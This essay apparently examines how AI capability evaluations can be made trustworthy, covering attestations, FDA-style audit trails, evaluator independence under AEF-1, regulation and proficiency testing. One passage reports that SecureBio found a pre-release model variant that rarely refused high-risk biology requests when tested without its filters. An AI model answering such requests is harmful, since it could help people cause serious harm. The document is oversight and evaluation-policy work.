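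### What an attestation cannot prove

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can share it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute. STREAM gives credit for the detail if the developer confirms in its report that it shared it and the party provides a relevant attestation, a signed statement about what it has seen and checked.

An attestation is most useful when it is specific. Readers learn very little from "We reviewed the evaluation and found it rigorous." For the invented test, a reviewer could state that she received all 200 questions and answers on a certain date, recalculated the total of 110, and traced 26 randomly chosen passes back to the logs without finding an error. She should also list what she didn't check and say who paid her. If she includes a hash of the files, anyone who later gets access can confirm that they are the ones she reviewed.

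Even this statement can't prove that she saw everything. If the team withheld four other runs, she could still truthfully attest to the one she received. Her statement would be stronger if she had also inspected the provider's invoice or watched the team run the test.

An outsider can't easily confirm that the model tested is the one the public will use. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had access to several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and presented results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". This wording is suitably cautious, because SecureBio could vouch for its own scores but had to rely on what it was told about the checkpoint. An assessor can partly check such a claim by repeating the test after release, although new safeguards may change the score.

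Readers can make this comparison when a report names the checkpoint and settings. In another report, SecureBio says it used the later of two pre-release checkpoints, with reasoning effort set to "xhigh". If the developer changes the model again before release, readers can at least see that the result came from an earlier version.

An attestation that the records are accurate doesn't show that the test is valid or the model is safe. A reviewer may recalculate every score correctly but lack the expertise to notice that the questions measure the wrong ability. Readers also have to trust the reviewer's independence, which is harder if the developer chose and paid her or can refuse her access to the next model. A second reviewer helps only if that person examines the records instead of relying on the first attestation.

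### Record-keeping rules in regulated laboratories

Laboratories that test drugs for regulators have a similar problem, because an inspector may arrive years after an experiment and need to know what happened. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects their data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). Three of these requirements would be especially useful for AI evaluations.

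An attributable record shows who made it. If five graders share one login, nobody can later tell which of them passed an answer. A contemporaneous record is made at the time of the work, so a grader should enter each mark when she decides on it rather than from memory a week later. An original record is the first one made, or a verified copy of it. A spreadsheet of the model's answers isn't a substitute for the log, because someone may have cut off a long answer while copying it.

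FDA's rules for electronic records and signatures (Title 21, Part 11 of the US Code of Federal Regulations) require secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time when someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The laboratory must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let inspectors examine it. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship.

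Suppose that in the invented test, a weaker model has 99 passes on Monday. On Thursday, someone changes its mark on question 57 from fail to pass, which brings the total to the threshold of 100. An ordinary spreadsheet may show only the new mark, but an audit trail would also show the old mark, who changed it and when. FDA's separate good laboratory practice rules also require a reason for changes to data. If the team recorded reasons too, a reviewer could see whether a third person had graded the answer to settle a dispute under the agreed procedure or someone had simply wanted a different result.

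It is unclear whether anyone has formally proposed applying ALCOA or Part 11 to AI capability evaluations. The closest proposal that STREAM discusses is "Audit Cards", a 2025 reporting format by Staufer and colleagues. Under this format, evaluators would report how others can review their work, including through audit trails. Reporting that an audit trail exists is less demanding than meeting detailed rules for keeping one. For uplift studies, STREAM points to trial registries and clinical guidelines such as CONSORT, but these mainly concern how researchers plan, analyse and report trials.

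Applying Part 11 in full would be expensive because it also requires laboratories to validate their computer systems and control access to them. In 2003, FDA announced that it would not strictly enforce several requirements, including some on validation and audit trails, while it re-examined the rules. The rules work partly because inspectors can demand the records, but an evaluator who adopts the rules voluntarily may never be inspected, though the law may still require them to keep or hand over records.

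A small team could adopt the most useful parts with little effort. It could give each grader a separate login, save the model's answers automatically, and use software that keeps every old mark. At the end of each day, it could send a hash of the records to someone outside the team. If anyone later changed Monday's marks, the records would no longer match the hash sent that evening. The hash can't show whether the marks were correct, so a reviewer would still need to read a sample of the answers.

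## Independent assessors, official guidance and the law

Good records help the public only if someone with no stake in the results can inspect them and publish their findings. A developer can still influence an outside team's evaluation by supplying a filtered version of the model, dictating the prompts, tying payment to the outcome or blocking publication. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) therefore define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and keep working from one model to the next.

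### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that turns these ideas into minimum conditions for a single evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published it in 2025. SecureBio helped write the standard and in 2026 published principles explaining how it applies the standard to biology.

The first condition is that evaluators have enough access and resources. Under AEF-1, they must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally also examine its internal workings. They also need enough time, and enough computing power to investigate unexpected results. SecureBio asks developers for snapshots close to the public product. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what a user could get if the safeguards failed. If SecureBio's access was too limited to assess something, it has to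 disclose this in its public report.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied. It never accepts money that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

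SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra before release shows why these conditions matter. SecureBio caught the variant that rarely refused high-risk requests because it could test the model without the separate filters. It could also publish the finding itself, so the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI to disclose it. The test's weak point was time, because SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, and it had used some of them before OpenAI supplied the replacement variant. Even an evaluator with full control of its methods can miss a problem if the developer sets a short deadline.

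SecureBio judges its own compliance with a standard that it helped to write, so readers have to take some of this on trust.

### Conflicts of interest that the checklist misses

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts that scientific journals routinely ask about. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

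Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in published material that Bak-Coleman cites, although the employment question did not require this. AEF-1 has a general clause on disclosing potential conflicts, but it leaves evaluators to decide what counts as one.

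AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It only requires a competitor's equity stake to be disclosed. A competitor may benefit from a harsh assessment, so this gap could produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. Two American heart associations let panel members with similar ties join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluation team could likewise let someone with a tie explain how a model works but not mark its borderline answers.

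Excluding everyone with a recent industry job would rule out many of the people who know how to test these systems. Asking assessors about their industry ties over the past four years would take almost no effort, and readers could decide for themselves how much a tie matters.

Future access is a harder problem. Because a developer chooses whom to invite next time, an evaluator may soften a report without being asked. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for funding that continues after unflattering findings, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees. It would also allow redactions only for a fixed period and for a few purposes, such as security and privacy.

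*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract between a developer and its evaluators cover access, information handling, independence and legal protection. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over the evaluators' notes. A developer that can delete those notes controls the raw records of its own assessment. The paper suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company, although each new team then has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

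Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members. This would prevent any single company from cutting off funding to an evaluator that embarrassed it, but the companies could still do so together unless outsiders ran the fund and contributions were compulsory.

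Control of equipment matters too. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. This is partly because the paper's definition of independence includes being able to continue without someone else's approval. Even so, a team using free credits from a developer can't promise to repeat its test next year.

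### What official guidance says about quality

Two official, non-binding documents describe how to run automated tests well. NIST released its draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released *Best Practice*, which builds on that draft.

| | NIST AI 800-2, initial draft | International Network guidance |
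|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Technical staff at developers, users of AI and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators, including new ones |
| Choosing a test | Covered | Covered |
| Running a test | Covered | Covered, with extra advice on elicitation |
| Results | Analysis and reporting | Uncertainty and records, but not interpretation |
| Agents | Covered where an automated benchmark tests them | Mostly left to other documents |
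| Uplift studies | Outside the draft | Excluded |

The Network's document also doesn't cover how to build a test, how to test safeguards, or how experts should assess specialised work. A team that follows it for the invented troubleshooting test will probably run the questions carefully and keep good logs. But the document won't help them find mistakes in the answer key or decide what a score of 55% means for the institute, and some of the worst errors in biology evaluations occur at those two stages.

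Its advice on records is more useful to outsiders. It advises evaluators to record the setup, keep the logs of both the tested model and the autograder, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. If the report mentions fewer final runs than the logs show, a reviewer can ask why.

Some of the numerical advice doesn't suit small biology tests. To prevent overfitting, the document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and keeping 20–30% for the final score. A team with 200 questions that kept a quarter for the final score would have only 50. The standard error of a 55% score would rise from 3.5 to 7.0 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 69%. The Network does call these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. A team with 200 validated questions should write a separate set for tuning and keep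 all 200 for the final run.

The Network has not worked out which steps an evaluator should prioritize when money is short. UK AISI reports that a discussion of open questions also did not settle how much evaluators should disclose or how flexible a report template should be.

### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

NTI convenes a working group with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The group covers only biology, but it includes evaluators from China, which doesn't belong to the International Network. SecureBio provides technical input. Participation is by invitation, the membership list is private, and participants may not attribute remarks to one another outside the meetings.

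The group plans a shared reporting template with fields for the objective, system tested, procedure, results, assumptions, uncertainty, limitations and the decision the result is meant to inform. If two institutes filled it in for the same model, a reader could see whether they had used the same settings. But as NTI acknowledges, even complete reports can't establish that two methods measure the same capability. Establishing that requires a study that compares the methods directly.

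Another planned exercise would give participants the same finding and ask what each would decide about safeguards, deployment and release. Suppose three of five organisations would add safeguards after reading the 55% result. The five may disagree about how strong the evidence is, who might use the model or how much risk is acceptable. Better statistics would help only with the first of these. Separating these sources of disagreement would show evaluators where more testing could change a decision.

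The group won't evaluate individual models, certify evaluations, audit or endorse companies' safety frameworks, or decide whether models are released. Participants may discuss only information that is already public. These limits probably make it easier for organisations in rival countries to take part, and they reduce the risk of spreading hazardous details. They also mean that nobody can cite the group as proof that an evaluation was sound. The group can improve the form that evaluators fill in, but someone else has to check what they write on it.

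### What regulators can demand

The law gives some regulators the power to check. In December 2026, the main rules stand as follows:

| Law | Timing | What it requires on evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Evaluations that reflect the state of the art, with documentation that the Commission can demand |
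| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published summaries of risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of safety incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audits |

The EU has the strongest investigative powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools, and to document their adversarial testing. The Commission can request this documentation and, if it isn't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

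The Act mentions access to source code and access through a programming interface. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that commented on draft rules in April, says the draft extends this to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. That would let the Commission test a model without its safeguards, which an outsider using the public product can't do.

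"State of the art" is vague, so the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice adds detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. As the International Network's guidance notes, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test. The chapter also expects signatories to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Deciding who counts as qualified is difficult, and the European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on it.

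The Code also asks for at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from picking flattering examples, but five are too few to check the grading. If a grader marks 10% of answers wrongly, a random sample of five will contain no grading errors 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more, and should whenever a score is close to a threshold.

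California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that accurately described a weak test could still comply.

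The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such requirement.

Two California bills proposed oversight of those who assess AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and its original version offered certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with standards of conduct and a way to report misconduct. Each bill lapsed when the legislative session ended in 2026 unless legislators had already passed it.

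At the federal level, there are only promises from companies. In September, six technology companies signed a White House document agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules and far less power than the companies they assess.

Neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 sets a minimum number of questions or a required level of agreement between graders. Regulators can demand records and explanations, but they will need specialists to judge whether the test was any good.

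### How other laboratories prove their competence

Laboratories that test drugs, food and water have dealt with similar problems for decades, and two of their systems are relevant here.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) governs safety studies that companies submit to regulators. A quality assurance unit inspects each study, and nobody in the unit may take part in a study it inspects. The unit compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement of what it inspected and when. An evaluation team could copy this by having one or two people check the frozen plan, watch a run and trace published numbers back to the logs. A team of five may be too small to spare anyone, but two small teams could inspect each other's work.

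The unit still belongs to the organisation it inspects, so it can catch carelessness but can't remove a developer's interest in a favourable result. GLP also mainly ensures that a report matches what happened in the laboratory, so a badly designed study can still follow every rule.

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for the technical competence of testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that uses an established method must verify that it can perform the method properly. If it invents or modifies a method, it must validate that method for its intended use. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' results. An outside body then accredits the laboratory for particular tests. By analogy, an AI evaluator might be accredited for multiple-choice benchmarks but not for agent evaluations or uplift studies.

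Accreditation works best when a method is stable and a known right answer exists. For example, a test organiser can add a measured amount of nitrate to water and see whether a laboratory finds it. Evaluators cannot set a language model's troubleshooting ability to a known level in this way, but they can check whether they would all give the same model the same score.

### A proficiency test for evaluators

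In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A version for AI evaluators could use the 200 troubleshooting questions, which contain nothing hazardous. The organiser would pick an open-weight model, freeze its files and settings, and give six evaluators access to it under a code name. None of them would know which model it was, what score to expect or how the others were doing.

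The evaluators begin by marking the same 200 saved answers with the same rubric. Beforehand, a panel of specialists has agreed that 110 of the answers are good. The organiser has also decided that a standard deviation of 5 passes is acceptable for this task. Each evaluator then gets a z-score:

z = (evaluator's result − reference value) ÷ acceptable standard deviation

In proficiency testing, a z-score between −2 and 2 is usually considered satisfactory. A score outside that range is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

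| Evaluator | Answers passed | z-score | Answers marked differently from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 0.2 | 9 |
| B | 108 | −0.4 | 40 |
| C | 113 | 0.6 | 11 |
| D | 104 | −1.2 | 10 |
| E | 96 | −2.8 | 18 |
| F | 127 | 3.4 | 21 |

F is far too lenient and has to find out why. E is too strict, and would have wrongly ruled the capability out because its total is below the threshold of 100. B's total is nearly right only because its mistakes almost cancelled out. It wrongly passed 19 answers and wrongly failed 21, which the organiser can see only by comparing individual answers. The mistakes might not cancel out with another model, so the organiser should collect every mark as well as the totals.

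Next, the evaluators put the questions to the model themselves. Their scores now also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 passes for one run. If the organiser allows for this, the acceptable standard deviation rises to about 6.7 (√(5² + 4.5²)), and an evaluator that reports 97 passes gets a z-score of −1.9, which is satisfactory. If every evaluator averages five runs, the acceptable standard deviation falls to about 5.4, and the same result gets a z-score of −2.4. Repeated runs therefore make it easier to tell a faulty setup from chance variation.

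The organiser could also include traps. It might send the same model under two code names to see whether an evaluator gives both the same score. It might also send a copy with a token limit that cuts off long answers, which a careful evaluator should notice and report.

Evaluators in this design may recognise the model from its style, and may work more carefully than usual because they know someone is checking. Six participants are too few to estimate how good evaluators are in general. Some questions should also be about deliberately spoiled experiments, in case the panel and the evaluators share a mistaken belief.

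NIST (2026) has begun to test volunteered models on hidden data in its own secure environment, with common metrics and scoring. This reduces contamination and makes the models' scores comparable, but it does not test the evaluators. The International Network has published three joint testing exercises, in which members mostly divided up the work, according to Adan and colleagues. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya contributed annotation and later task design but had no documented role in running them. In a proficiency test, every institute would instead do the whole job separately, and Kenya's might do it better than the institutes that usually lead.

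### Binding standards now or later

The case for binding rules is that voluntary reporting lets the companies with the most to lose choose what to publish. Even the detailed model reports from spring 2025 had gaps that would have taken little effort to fill. A company that fills such gaps voluntarily may look worse than a rival that discloses less, and a rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage.

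Binding rules could also preserve bad methods. If a 2023 law had required every developer to publish its score on MMLU's virology questions, companies would have spent years reporting scores distorted by wrong answer keys. NIST cites the rapid change in testing methods as a reason to leave specific prescriptions out of its proposed general standard. Developers and outside evaluators told NPR that the science is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Auditors required to apply today's methods might give false reassurance with a government's authority.

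Cost is a serious objection only to some rules. Saving logs and recording the date of each change costs little, but if every new model needed a laboratory trial, only the richest companies could comply. Accreditation fees might also drive out the small academic groups that build many of the benchmarks.

The greatest danger is probably paper compliance, in which a poor test meets every formal requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. For example, a developer might cite a completed audit in court even though the auditor had checked only that the right documents existed.

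These objections apply mainly to rules that prescribe a method, and much less to a duty to keep original answers and marks, disclose who paid, report every final run and let a qualified reviewer inspect the files. Those duties would remain useful even if every current benchmark fell out of use, and they would help researchers find out which methods work. Lawmakers could reasonably impose them now and leave question formats, sample sizes and thresholds to guidance that experts can revise each year.

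Mandatory audits fall between the two. They need auditors who would reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and nobody has yet shown that biology evaluators would. If annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, evaluators have about a year to check this with proficiency tests.
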